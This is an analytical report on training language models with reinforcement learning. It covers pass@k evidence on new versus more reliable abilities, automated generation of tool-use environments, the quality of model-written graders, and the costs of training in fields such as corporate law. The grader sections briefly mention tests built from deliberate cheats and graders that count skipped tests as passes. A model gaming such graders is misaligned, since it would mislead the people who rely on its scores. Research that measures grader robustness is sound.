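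Gains from reinforcement learning can be narrow even within mathematics. *Select and Improve* (2026) used two types of arithmetic problem, one suited to working forwards from the start and the other to working backwards from the result. When a model had seen examples of only one strategy, reinforcement learning improved it on the problems suited to that strategy and made essentially no difference on the others. A model that had seen both strategies could use either. This gives vendors a reason to include several strategies in the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning.

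There is almost no direct evidence on whether practice in one profession helps in another. Mercor trained its models on banking, consulting and law together, so we can't tell from its results whether legal tasks helped with banking. Someone would have to train a model on law alone and then test it on accounting or medicine. Surge's results on Toolathlon come closest to such evidence. Its model showed the broadest gains in tasks that, like customer support, involve fetching data, applying conditions and producing an orderly result. It remained weak at monitoring computer systems and using the note-taking program Notion, though there were only nine such tasks.

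Skills such as finding files and checking totals probably carry over from legal tasks to accounting, but a model probably won't learn accounting rules from them. I think it would therefore be safer for an accounting firm to test before buying.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it used to do only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the untrained model many attempts at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

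Suppose a model completes a task on 2% of attempts, and training raises that to 60%. This is a large gain on a single attempt, but the untrained model could already do the task occasionally. Given 256 attempts, it would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶).

Yue and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model's success rate within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. In another experiment, training raised the success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but lowered it with 256. The model had become more consistent by losing some of its variety, including some rare approaches that worked.

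A model with hundreds of attempts might hit the right number by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the untrained model's answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a correct argument. The researchers also found that imitating a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve, which ordinary reinforcement learning had not done.

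Their study did not rule out that longer training would give a different result, or that models would learn more by acting in environments than by solving problems in a single reply.

#### What longer training shows

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence that training improves reasoning, but also that a model can already solve some of the problems it seems to learn. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they attribute to better reasoning. They also checked 29 problems that another small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

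By contrast, training has extended what models can solve on puzzles that they rarely meet in ordinary text. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a longer training project that did this on puzzles the model had been bad at. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained in stages solved every problem in an artificial family designed to need new strategies. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar gain on logic puzzles. The size of the model matters as well as the subject. On the AIME mathematics exam, that paper's smaller model followed Yue and colleagues' pattern, but its larger trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the untrained one had.

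Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report one of the clearest cases of a model learning a new strategy. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to simplify logical circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. It could also apply the shortcuts it had learned to a type of circuit that had never required them in training. The original model could already do the basic steps, and training combined them into a reliable method.

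#### What happens when the model can act

There is less evidence from environments. Zhai and colleagues gave their search model questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. Given 64 attempts at each question, the model solved 81 of 100 after training, up from 77. It solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before. The researchers conclude that training does extend what tool-using agents can do.

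The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had no effect and the six questions that only one model solved were split at random, the trained model would get at least five of them about 11% of the time. On the mathematics problems, where the researchers found no effect, there were also six that only one model solved, three for each model. A larger test might confirm the finding. The comparison with imitation is stronger, because a model that had imitated worked solutions to the same training questions solved only 73.

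Training made Surge's model more reliable on Toolathlon. The model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training. The number it solved in at least one run rose from 32 to 38, but three runs are too few to tell whether the original model could have solved those additional tasks with more attempts.

For office work, reliability may matter as much as new ability. A model that gets a tax calculation right once in 50 attempts is of little use unless someone can tell which attempt is correct. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model on the revised APEX-Agents test in September, succeeded in all four of its runs on only 56.3% of the tasks.

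#### When can practice add something new?

Several studies suggest that both sides are right, but about different starting points. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains when the model had 128 attempts at a task, but only if pre-training had covered such tasks lightly and they were at the edge of what the model could do. A model has little left to discover in mathematics problems it has seen thousands of times in text, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never solves a task.

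Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested that second condition with an exercise simple enough to control completely. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit number to the end, and another adds three to the first digit. Qu taught small models to perform each operation almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. Some models had also seen a few worked examples of combinations. These are the results for one of the models, with one attempt per problem:

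| Worked examples of combinations | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |

This model could do both steps, but without examples it never combined them correctly, so it had no success to learn from. A different model did improve without examples, from 0% to 47.6%. Qu found from its records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to start the learning. The exercise is far simpler than any office task, but it shows why a few demonstrations can make a large set of practice tasks useful.

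Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the same idea to competition mathematics. They first gave each model up to 256 attempts at each problem to identify those it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. A stronger model then wrote solutions to about 20 of these, and the model in training learned to imitate them before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability came at least partly from the stronger model, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about imitation.

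The order of training can matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised its success rate on school mathematics, whether it had 1 attempt at each problem or 32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the 32-attempt rate. So although worked solutions can help a model get its first success on hard tasks, they can also narrow the range of approaches it tries.

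Practice has a firmer limit when the model lacks the necessary facts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model and found that hard problems extended its reasoning, but it describes the knowledge from pre-training as a rigid upper bound. If a tax rule is neither in a model's memory nor in the files it can read, more attempts at applying the rule are unlikely to supply it.

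A buyer can check for this cheaply by testing the chosen model on a sample of tasks before ordering thousands. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models which solved more problems in repeated attempts before reinforcement learning generally also did so afterwards. If the model occasionally solves the sample tasks, training will probably make it more reliable. If it fails all of them in 64 or 128 attempts, and the graders are sound, the money is better spent first on reference documents, worked examples or a stronger model.

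## Can AI build the environments instead of people?

AI models can write working environments for tool use at about a dollar each, and small models improve by practising in them. Graders are the weak point. In an October 2026 comparison, the top-ranked model wrote graders that accepted only 67% of correct solutions. Automation therefore works best where a program can easily check whether a task is complete.

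Coding pipelines such as SWE-smith and GLM-5's have the advantage of starting from real projects. For a booking system or an office application, a model usually has to invent the software, data, tasks and graders.

### How EnvScaler writes an environment

At Renmin University of China, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, automated all of this. Suppose their pipeline comes across a request to change the delivery address on an order:

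1. A model reads requests from two public collections and keeps those that imply a system with stored data. From this one it infers an order-management system. Software then removes near-duplicate systems.
2. The model plans what data the system holds, its rules (for example, that nobody can change an order after it ships) and its tools.
3. It writes the data structure and each tool as Python code, and a program joins the pieces into one file.
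4. A testing model that can't see the code makes 100 calls to the tools, some of them deliberately wrong, such as deleting something that doesn't exist. A checking model reads the code, the reply and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. The pipeline discards any environment that scores below 85%.
5. A model fills the system with invented customers and orders, then writes a difficult task that fits them.
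6. It breaks the task into conditions and writes a short function to check each one against the final data. The score is the share of conditions met, so the route the model took doesn't matter.

This produced 191 environments, with an average of 19 tools each, and about 7,000 "scenarios", each a task with its own starting data and grader.

On average, each environment cost $1.02 in model calls, including 77 cents for the 100 test calls, and each scenario cost about 6 cents. At those rates, the whole collection would cost about $640, or 9 cents per task, excluding rejected environments and the researchers' time.

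The team used 140 environments for imitation, with a larger model supplying the examples, and the other 51 for reinforcement learning. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Multi-Turn (calling software functions over several turns) | 28.88 | 37.62 | 37.00 | 41.88 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service for a shop and an airline) | 38.19 | 42.30 | 41.35 | 44.81 |
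| ACEBench-Agent (jobs that need several tools) | 60.00 | 63.05 | 71.67 | 72.50 |

(The paper's table for reinforcement learning alone appears to swap the headings of the last two tests. The figures here follow the starting scores.)

Some of the improvement came from the larger model's examples, especially on ACEBench-Agent. In a separate imitation experiment, a smaller model improved fastest over the first 20 environments. The model did about as well when trained on the half of the environments least similar to the test as on the most similar half, so it was probably learning general habits of tool use.

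The gains look less secure in another team's tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, tested the EnvScaler-trained model on a broader version of the function-calling test. It scored 36.8, compared with 53.8 for the original model, and nearly all of the loss came from short, single-turn requests. It gained only one point on the multi-turn part, where Song and colleagues had reported a gain of 13. But it gained 13 points on a newer version of Tau-Bench, perhaps because EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with that test.

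Wang and colleagues, who built a competing pipeline, used a different set-up, in which even the untrained model scored 15 points higher on the multi-turn part than it had for Song and colleagues. Still, a buyer should test a model trained this way on simple requests as well as complicated ones.

### Three other pipelines

Wang and colleagues' own pipeline, which is separate from the similarly named *Agent-World*, starts with the names of 100 popular websites. A model invents 1,000 applications and writes ten tasks for each before writing any software, so that the database and tools contain what the tasks need. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and can try up to five times. Each application cost about 57 cents, including its ten tasks.

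*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each, for assistants like OpenClaw that handle a user's email, calendar and other services. Each environment holds a single task, so the 8 cents is comparable to EnvScaler's cost per task, not its cost per environment. *ClawEnvKit* used the environments to test models and did not train any on them.

*ASTRA* (2026), from the Chinese property company Beike, has a model write a question that takes several steps, along with the answer to each step. The model then writes a tool for each step that needs one, and the pipeline keeps the tool only if it returns the expected answer. The model being trained earns a higher reward for solving more steps with fewer wasted tool calls. After imitation and reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 49.6% to 64.3% on BFCL Multi-Turn and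 by 12 to 14 points on two other tests of tool use.

All four pipelines still depend on something that people supplied:

| Pipeline | What people supplied | How the pipeline checked its work |
|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | Two collections of existing tasks | A model judged 100 trial calls per environment |
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | The code had to run |
| ClawEnvKit | A request in ordinary language and a library of simulated services | Programs and models checked the format, whether the task covered the request, and whether it looked solvable |
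| ASTRA | Source texts and descriptions of tools | Each tool had to return the expected answer |

None of these checks requires a model to complete the whole task. *ClawEnvKit* reports that 100% of its tasks are valid, but that means they passed its own validator, which uses a single model call to judge whether a task is solvable. The models it tested averaged between 44% and 59%, and some of the missing points may be due to impossible tasks. ASTRA's check can also pass a tool that does little more than return one stored answer, which may be wrong.

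### Many generated tasks can't be completed

Wang and colleagues had two AI models examine 100 environments from their own pipeline, Agent World Model, and 100 from EnvScaler. The models judged that bugs blocked 12–14% of Agent World Model's tasks and 47–57% of EnvScaler's. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it points to a real gap in EnvScaler's testing. EnvScaler's 100 trial calls test the tools before the tasks exist, so a task can require something that none of the tools does, even if they all work properly.

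Generated websites have similar problems. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 of them, with 6,842 tasks, and found that a model could complete only 48.6% of the tasks as generated. Links led nowhere, pages contradicted each other and necessary buttons were missing. Automatic checking and repair raised the share to 94.8%. The pipeline repairs each site until it has a sequence of actions that completes each task.

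*Envs-FORGE* (2026) applies a similar rule to command-line tasks. A model writes the instruction, files, solution and tests together, and the task enters training only if the solution passes the tests. Passing shows that the parts are consistent, but if the model misunderstood the task, the solution and the tests may contain the same mistake.

Requiring a successful solution can also limit the tasks to those the generating model can already do. *AutoGym* (2026) observes that models can often solve tasks that a model of similar ability wrote in a single pass, however convoluted the wording, and calls the difficulty of such tasks "largely cosmetic". These tasks may still help train a much smaller model, but they would be of little use for training a leading one.

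### Adapting environments that people built

A model can also change an existing environment without changing its grader. In *EnvHarness* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues, a team mainly from Google, had a model attempt a task several times. A second copy of the same model read the attempts, identified a weakness and wrote a layer of code between the first model and the environment.

For example, if the model submits code repairs without running the tests, the new layer can refuse a submission until the model has run them. In a simulated household, the layer can hide a mug in a closed drawer so that the model has to search for it. The layer can also make a task easier by completing some of the steps in advance. New attempts then show whether the changed task is solvable and still challenging. The original human-built grader marks every version.

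The researchers compared 300 environments from each of three sources on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug fixes:

| Source of practice | Score |
|---|---|
| No practice | 47.67% |
| Bugs planted by SWE-smith | 50.37% |
| Original environments | 52.13% |
| Environments aimed at the model's weaknesses | 54.79% |

In this comparison, the researchers turned the model's attempts into written advice, which they called skills, and gave it the relevant pieces during the test, without changing its weights. Reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, might rank the sources differently. The 2.7-point lead over the original environments is also no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs in the paper's main SWE-bench experiment.

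A separate experiment did use reinforcement learning to update a small model's weights. Training on the adapted environments instead of the original ones raised success on familiar kinds of household task from 81.4% to 87.9% and in a web shop from 66.0% to 67.4%, but lowered it on unfamiliar household tasks from 89.6% to 88.8%. The results support adapting environments to a model's weaknesses, but the experiment included no generated environments and its tasks were much simpler than office work.

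### Why a dollar and $2,000 don't buy the same thing

EnvScaler's $1 cost covers calls to a model, while the $2,000 that an AI company may pay for a task covers an expert's hours, other people's reviews, the vendor's margin and sometimes exclusive rights.

The two products also contain different information. When a model invents an order-management system, it uses what it already knows about shops. Practising in that system can make another model more reliable at looking up records, following rules and changing the right entry. But a generated environment is unlikely to teach a model which valuation method suits a particular kind of deal, unless the generating model already knew. A banker can put that knowledge into the task and the rubric.

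Generated tasks are therefore a cheap way to teach a model habits of tool use, which probably account for part of the gains from expert-written tasks too. A company could teach its model those habits in generated environments first, then pay experts to write tasks that teach professional judgement.

Since a broken task also wastes computing, even a developer that gets its tasks almost free has good reason to pay for checking them.

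### More tasks or better tasks?

Mechanize, which builds expensive tasks by hand, argues against generating tasks on a large scale. Erdil and colleagues say that, for a fixed budget, making more tasks means each one gives a weaker signal and covers a narrower part of the work. They expected AI companies to move from generated tasks to full-time experts who spend months building up context.

Some of the evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues graded the difficulty of function-calling problems by the number of calls each needed. Training on generated tasks raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score by 26.7 points on simple problems, 15.3 on medium ones and only 1.1 on hard ones. On conversations with customers, the gain fell from 9.3 points on simple tasks to 4.5 on hard ones. If leading models already handle the simple cases, they would probably gain much less.

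The argument for automation is that people can't build enough environments or replace them quickly enough. Hand-built collections are small (τ²-Bench, for example, has only three environments) and stay the same while models improve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to grading, since people can't inspect everything a model does in training, and longer attempts take more work to inspect.

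The number of environments matters in some experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained a model in 10 of their environments, its performance fell sharply, probably because it overfitted. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. At their average price, 526 environments cost about $300. The same number of $20,000 website clones would cost $10.5 million, though each clone would be a far closer copy of a real product. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek also generated thousands of environments for its V3.2 model, so at least one major developer considers the method useful.

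Part of the disagreement is about whether a generator can make a task harder in a way that teaches the model something. Adding steps or complicated wording is easy. *EnvHarness* suggests that designing a task around a mistake the model keeps making is more promising, but that study relied on graders built by people.

The answer also depends on the field. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out that environments written as code only work where someone can specify the rules in a program, which is possible for an order system but mostly not for a tense negotiation with a client. Good measurements of what generated environments lack would make the question easier to settle. A survey of environments by Li and colleagues finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less to measure diversity, complexity and realism.

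### Tasks from people using a product

A company with its own product can take tasks from its customers' work, as Cursor can with coding. *ClawEnvKit* cites two similar projects for personal assistants, OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw, which train on records of real use. Such records are realistic, but they limit training to what users ask for. A tax assistant may get thousands of questions about ordinary expenses and hardly any about a company moving abroad. Records also often omit the correct result. The company may have to infer it from whether the customer kept, changed or undid the model's work, and a customer can easily accept a mistake without noticing.

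*Fara-1.5* (2026) uses recordings to make generated software more realistic. People record themselves using a type of application. An AI agent then builds a copy, and people guide it until the copy behaves like the original in the recordings, which usually takes three to five rounds. A model writes the tasks from a few human-written examples. The developers made six environments this way, including email, a calendar and a marketplace.

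This division of labour suits office software well. The people show what normal use looks like, which takes them much less time than programming the copy.

### Rubrics written by models

EnvScaler's list of conditions is already a simple rubric, which a model writes and code checks. This works for tasks like changing an address, because the new address is either in the database or not. Grading the quality of a written answer usually requires a judging model as well as code. *ClawEnvKit* bases at most 55% of the score for completing a task on the judging model's assessment, and the rest on records of what the assistant did.

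Wang and colleagues compared ways of combining the two. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with three kinds of grader and measured its score on function calling:

| Grader used in training | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| A judging model alone | 55.5 |
| Code alone | 60.0 |
| A judging model that also sees the results of the code | 65.9 |

Code can wrongly fail an attempt when the environment itself breaks, which the judge can detect from the record. The code, in turn, keeps the judge from relying on the model's own account of the attempt. Even with both, the reward changed for about 9% of attempts when GPT-5.1 marked each one five times.

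Neither experiment shows that a model can write a good rubric for a legal memo or a company valuation. *ClawEnvKit* found that its generated tasks scored slightly higher than human-written ones for clarity and coherence, but a model gave those scores without seeing the code containing the human-written grading rules. Yang, Fu and colleagues caution that rubrics and judging models are always stand-ins for the real aim. If one model writes the task, the reference answer and the rubric, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three, and a judge from the same model family may share it.

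### Can a model check work that it can't do?

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on graders. It gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks and asked them to write a grader for each task. It ran the graders on 4,993 hidden examples, which included unusual but correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate cheats.

GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with graders that accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of incorrect ones. Every model was better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. On average across the models, graders accepted 79% of correct solutions when they only had to check tool calls, 40% when they checked code repairs, and 28% when they checked changes to a system such as a bank's database, which is the closest of the three to office work.

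One task was to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why another account was closing. GPT-6 Astra's grader had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless command for looking up past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that command, so the grader rejected them all. GPT-6 Astra had tested the grader on its own solution, which didn't use the command, but even that test never passed, because the model had used up its allowance for running code. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall results.

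Most wrong rejections came from graders that rejected everything. In several sets of GPT-6 Astra's graders, about a third were like this. Such a grader only wastes computing in training, and does less harm than one that accepts one valid method and rejects another.

Running one correct solution through each grader would expose the graders that reject everything, but a task that no model can do may not have a correct solution to run. Yin and colleagues' main results don't separate tasks that the models could solve from tasks they couldn't, so it is unclear how much worse graders get on tasks that no model can do.

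In some fields, developers can get around the problem in two ways. They can start with the answer, as SWE-smith does when it breaks working code, so that the tests exist before the task does. They can also choose tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a program can instantly confirm that a hospital rota follows all its rules, even if finding such a rota is very hard.

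Grading professional advice often takes expert knowledge. For example, a grader for a memo on transferring a lawsuit needs to know which court has jurisdiction. If the model that writes the grader doesn't know, the grader may reward confident memos that are wrong. An expert can supply the missing knowledge, but experts aren't a perfect standard either. Yin and colleagues threw out 45 of their original 267 tasks because the graders or answer keys in the existing benchmarks were faulty. In 35 of those, the grader counted skipped tests as passes. Yang, Fu and colleagues say that as tasks approach the limits of what experts can do, the people judging them may need help from models to find the errors.

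For now, a sensible compromise is to have an expert write one correct solution, some acceptable alternatives and a few tempting mistakes, and have a model turn them into a grader. Running the grader on the expert's examples then shows whether it rejects good work. Yin and colleagues recommend testing graders on such permitted variations, though they haven't measured how much it helps.

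## What does it cost to improve a model in one narrow domain?

For a field like corporate law, 2,000 expert-written tasks cost roughly $0.4–$4 million. Computing adds tens of thousands of dollars for a company training an open model, and several million for a leading AI company. The total is:

worlds + tasks × (writing + checking) + computing + engineering and testing

A company pays for some of these once and for others with every new model:

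| Part | What makes it grow | Cost for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | The number of simulated companies | Little, since new tasks can use old worlds |
| Writing and checking | The number of tasks | Only for tasks that have become too easy or out of date |
| Computing | Tasks, attempts per task and length of attempts | The full amount again |
| Engineering and testing | The complexity of the tools more than the number of tasks | Some new tuning and a new round of tests |

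### A corporate-law example

Suppose a company buys 2,000 corporate-law tasks, about as many as Mercor used in its larger experiments. Barber and Denain heard from buyers and sellers that tasks cost $200–$2,000 each, so the set would cost $400,000 to $4 million. This price probably includes part of the cost of the environments, since vendors often sell tasks and environments together.

A company that hires the experts itself pays for the worlds separately. At 17 tasks per world, it needs about 118 worlds, which cost $2.8 million at $24,000 each. Writing and checking the tasks at $1,000 each adds $2 million, for a total of $4.8 million. Fitting 34 tasks into each world would cut the total to $3.4 million.

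To estimate the computing for an open model, take 16 attempts per task, as in Mercor's September experiment, and 2 million tokens per attempt, as in its February one. The lowest price that Foody and colleagues found for running GLM-4.7 was $0.50 per million input tokens. One pass through the tasks then costs:

2,000 × 16 × 2,000,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $32,000

This is a serving price, which covers having a finished model read text. Training costs more, partly because tokens a model writes cost more than tokens it reads, and partly because other machines have to update the model. In Mercor's largest run, eight machines updated the model for every 12 that produced attempts, which alone would raise the cost from $32,000 to about $53,000. Each pass also needs 32,000 sandboxes and, at 4.6 criteria per legal task, about 147,000 decisions by a judging model. Trial runs, failed runs and second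 passes add to the cost.

However, GLM-4.7 can hold only 200,000 tokens at a time, so the 2 million presumably count the same documents many times, as the model rereads them at every step. Training software can store much of that work instead of repeating it, which would lower the cost.

Erdil and colleagues estimate that a leading AI company spends $2,400 on computing per task, assuming it uses each task five times. At that rate, computing for 2,000 tasks would cost $4.8 million.

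| | Open model, one pass | Leading AI company, five uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tasks | $0.4–$4 million | $0.4–$4 million |
| Computing | $32,000 | $4.8 million |
| Computing as a share of the two | 1–7% | 55–92% |

The first company spends most of its money on tasks. Even if the extra costs of training raised its computing bill tenfold, to $320,000, it would still spend more on tasks at the lowest price. The leading company spends more on computing than on tasks, even at the highest task price. If it used each task only once, computing would cost $960,000, which is more than the tasks would cost at the lowest price but less than at the highest.

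The first company can therefore afford to repeat a training run but not to buy a second set of tasks, so it should negotiate hard and check the tasks it receives. Having a second expert solve 200 randomly chosen tasks would cost about $28,000.

### Engineering and testing

Mercor and the SkyRL team went through three stages of preparation, which included repairing the tools, before they spent much on computing.

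The team also had to keep exact records of the model's tokens. A harness usually passes text back and forth, but training adjusts the probabilities of particular tokens, and the same text can break into tokens in more than one way. For example, `<search>` might be three tokens, or two if `<search` is a single token. If the software converts the model's output to text and then back into tokens, training may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. The team rewrote its harness to pass the original tokens along.

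They also checked that the probabilities calculated by the machines that produce attempts nearly matched those calculated by the machines that update the model. This exposed a fault in how several software features worked together, which could have spoiled the training without any error message.

The team then tried different settings on the smaller model. In one version, the model got a notice to finish when it had only 20% of its working memory left. Fewer attempts ran out of room and scored zero, and Mercor credits this with a gain of 3.0 points, although the models didn't get the notice during the test. Ignoring attempts that ran too long, instead of penalising them, lowered the score by 1.5 points. Differences this small are easy to misread, because the score from one run of the 480 test tasks can vary by 1 to 3 points, so the team tested each version three times. At about $1 per attempt,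 that would cost about $1,440 per version.

Most of this cost is salaries. Three engineers working for three months would cost $225,000, at $300,000 a year each including overheads. These figures are assumptions, and a team new to this kind of training could need much longer. Mercor has published its training script, so later teams can skip some of the work.

### The cost of one point

The September experiment also allows a rough estimate of what an improvement costs. The larger model's score rose by 11.18 points after training on 1,928 tasks. At $200–$2,000 each, the tasks would cost $386,000 to $3.86 million, or roughly $34,000 to $345,000 per point for tasks alone. This is only an illustration, because the real price of the tasks is not public. The tasks covered banking, consulting and law, so the figure is not the price of a point in one profession.

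Other experiments imply different costs per point at the same assumed prices. Surge's customer-support model gained 11.4 points from 1,000 tasks, or about $18,000 to $176,000 per point. Mercor's January experiment used 874 tasks for a gain of less than 3.8 points, or at least $46,000 to $460,000 per point. Points on Surge's and Mercor's tests aren't equivalent, but both of Mercor's experiments used the same test, and their cost per point still differed by a third or more. A buyer shouldn't expect a vendor's best result to repeat with another model.

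These figures are also averages, and the next point usually costs more. He and colleagues measured failure as minus the logarithm of the success rate, and found that doubling the number of distinct tasks cut a small model's avoidable failure in mathematics and code by about 16%. Suppose the same rule held for Mercor's large model and all its remaining failures were avoidable. At a success rate of 27.3%, its failure is −ln 0.273, or about 1.30. Doubling the set with another 1,928 tasks would cut that to about 1.09, or a success rate of 33.6%, a gain of 6.3 points. Each of those points would cost $61,000 to $612,000, nearly twice as much as before. The rule may not hold for office work, but a buyer who multiplies the earlier average cost per point by the number of points still needed will probably budget too little.

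### What makes a field cheap or expensive?

At the rate Nebius reported for its automated pipeline, 2,000 bug-fixing tasks would cost about $120 in model calls, less than the price of one cheap legal task.

Karpathy set out three conditions for a model to practice a task in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted. The model must be able to restart from the same point, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. Public code meets all three, because copying it costs almost nothing and the tests already exist. A legal memo can meet the first two, but somebody has to write a rubric before it can be scored automatically.

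A model needs to be able to practise a task many times, as well as have an answer that is easy to check. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asked why models had improved so much more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding. It is easy to tell whether an online order went through, but a thousand copies of a model can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, so somebody first has to build a replica of the site. Patel calls the missing quality "grindability". He also mentions other causes, such as the amount of material a model has to take in. An hour of video, for example, uses about a million tokens.

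Some work can't be reproduced in a training environment at any price. Nobody can rerun a lawsuit to see which argument would have won, and a single result may take years. A vendor can still write tasks about whether a contract allows a merger, because an expert can give the answer immediately. Those tasks may improve a model's legal analysis without making it much better at deciding when to settle.

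Paying expert wages multiplies the cost of everything that people have to write. Longer assignments cost more because experts need more time to write and check them, and the model uses more tokens to attempt them. At the same price per token, an attempt of 2 million tokens costs 20 times as much as one of 100,000.

Improving a model in a new field costs less if the model has already practised something similar. Mercor's February model learned, among other things, to run code and find the right files. A model that had already learned those skills from banking tasks would need fewer legal tasks, because less of its practice would go to learning them again. A company planning to cover several professions can therefore budget less for the later ones, though nobody has measured how much less.

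These rough rankings put the factors together:

| Work | How to check it | How to copy the setting | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in public code | Existing tests | Copy the project | Very low |
| Calculating a tax bill | Compare the figures | Supply the records and rules | Moderate |
| Writing a memo on a takeover | An expert's rubric | Have experts invent a company | High |
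| Winning a lawsuit | Wait for the court | Impossible to copy fully | No direct way to train |

### Tasks wear out

A task loses value as the model gets better at it. Once the pass rate climbs well past the 70% at which Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task, more and more of the computing goes to waste too. With 16 attempts per group, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is:

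1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Pass rate (p) | Groups the model can learn from | Most it can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | 50 points |
| 70% | over 99% | 30 points |
| 90% | 81% | 10 points |
| 95% | 56% | 5 points |
| 99% | 15% | 1 point |

At a pass rate of 99%, the company pays for nearly seven groups of attempts to get one the model can learn from, and the pass rate can rise by at most one percentage point.

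Leading models can reach this stage quickly. The best score on Mercor's test rose from 24% in January 2026 to 84% on the later leaderboard, although some of the rise is because the test was revised in between. Tasks that were suitably hard for a leading model in January could be nearly useless for training its successor by the end of the year. The same tasks could still suit an open model that passes 16% of them, so vendors have a reason to offer old tasks to companies whose models are further behind.

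A task is also worth more if a company can use it to train more models. A $1,000 task costs $200 per use if the company trains five models on it, but $500 if it becomes too easy after two. Erdil and colleagues assume five uses, which is a riskier assumption when models improve quickly.

A world stays useful for longer than the tasks in it. Experts can write harder questions about the same invented takeover for about $1,000 each, without spending another $24,000 on emails and accounts. Old tasks can also be used to check that a new model hasn't lost an ability. But laws change, and a task with an outdated answer trains the model to apply the wrong rule. Having an expert solve all 2,000 tasks again would cost about $280,000, so it makes sense to record which laws each task depends on and recheck only the tasks affected by a change.

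### Alternatives to buying tasks

#### Improving the harness

Fixing the tools should come before training, because training on broken ones wastes the tasks. Mercor's repairs raised the smaller model's mean score by six points before any training. If the repairs took two engineers a month, they would have cost about $50,000 at the salaries assumed above, or about $8,000 per point. This isn't strictly comparable with the cost per point for tasks, because that figure uses a stricter measure of success and a different model, but the gap is wide. The repairs may also help the next model, though they only fix failures that the tools cause.

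A company still needs some tasks to test whether a change helps. A test set of 100 tasks at $1,000 each costs $100,000. Interviewees from Prime Intellect told Sequoia Capital that a company can use the same environment to compare models and instructions, so it can try those cheaper options before paying for training.

#### Imitating worked answers

A company can let a stronger model attempt the tasks, keep the answers that pass, and train a cheaper model to imitate them. A 2-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $20, so if half the attempts succeed, one good answer to each of 2,000 tasks would cost about $80,000. The stronger model's provider must allow this use, and the company still needs the tasks and a way to recognise a good answer.

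Experts can also write answers for the model to copy. Under the earlier assumptions, writing the problem and reference answer takes four and a half hours, so leaving out the rubric, the second solution and the review would cut the cost of a task from $1,000 to $450. The real saving would be smaller, because somebody should review the answers before a model copies them. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells training infrastructure, argues that reinforcement learning is more useful than imitation when no good examples exist, because a company can use computing power to make up for scarce expertise.

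#### Renting a training service

Some firms will run the training for a customer. A market guide by rosikand, *The rl data and fine-tuning market*, lists nine, including Applied Compute, Thinking Machines Lab and Prime Intellect. The last two seem to sell a product that customers operate themselves, while the others work more like consultancies. The guide gives no prices, and a consultancy's quote will depend on the project.

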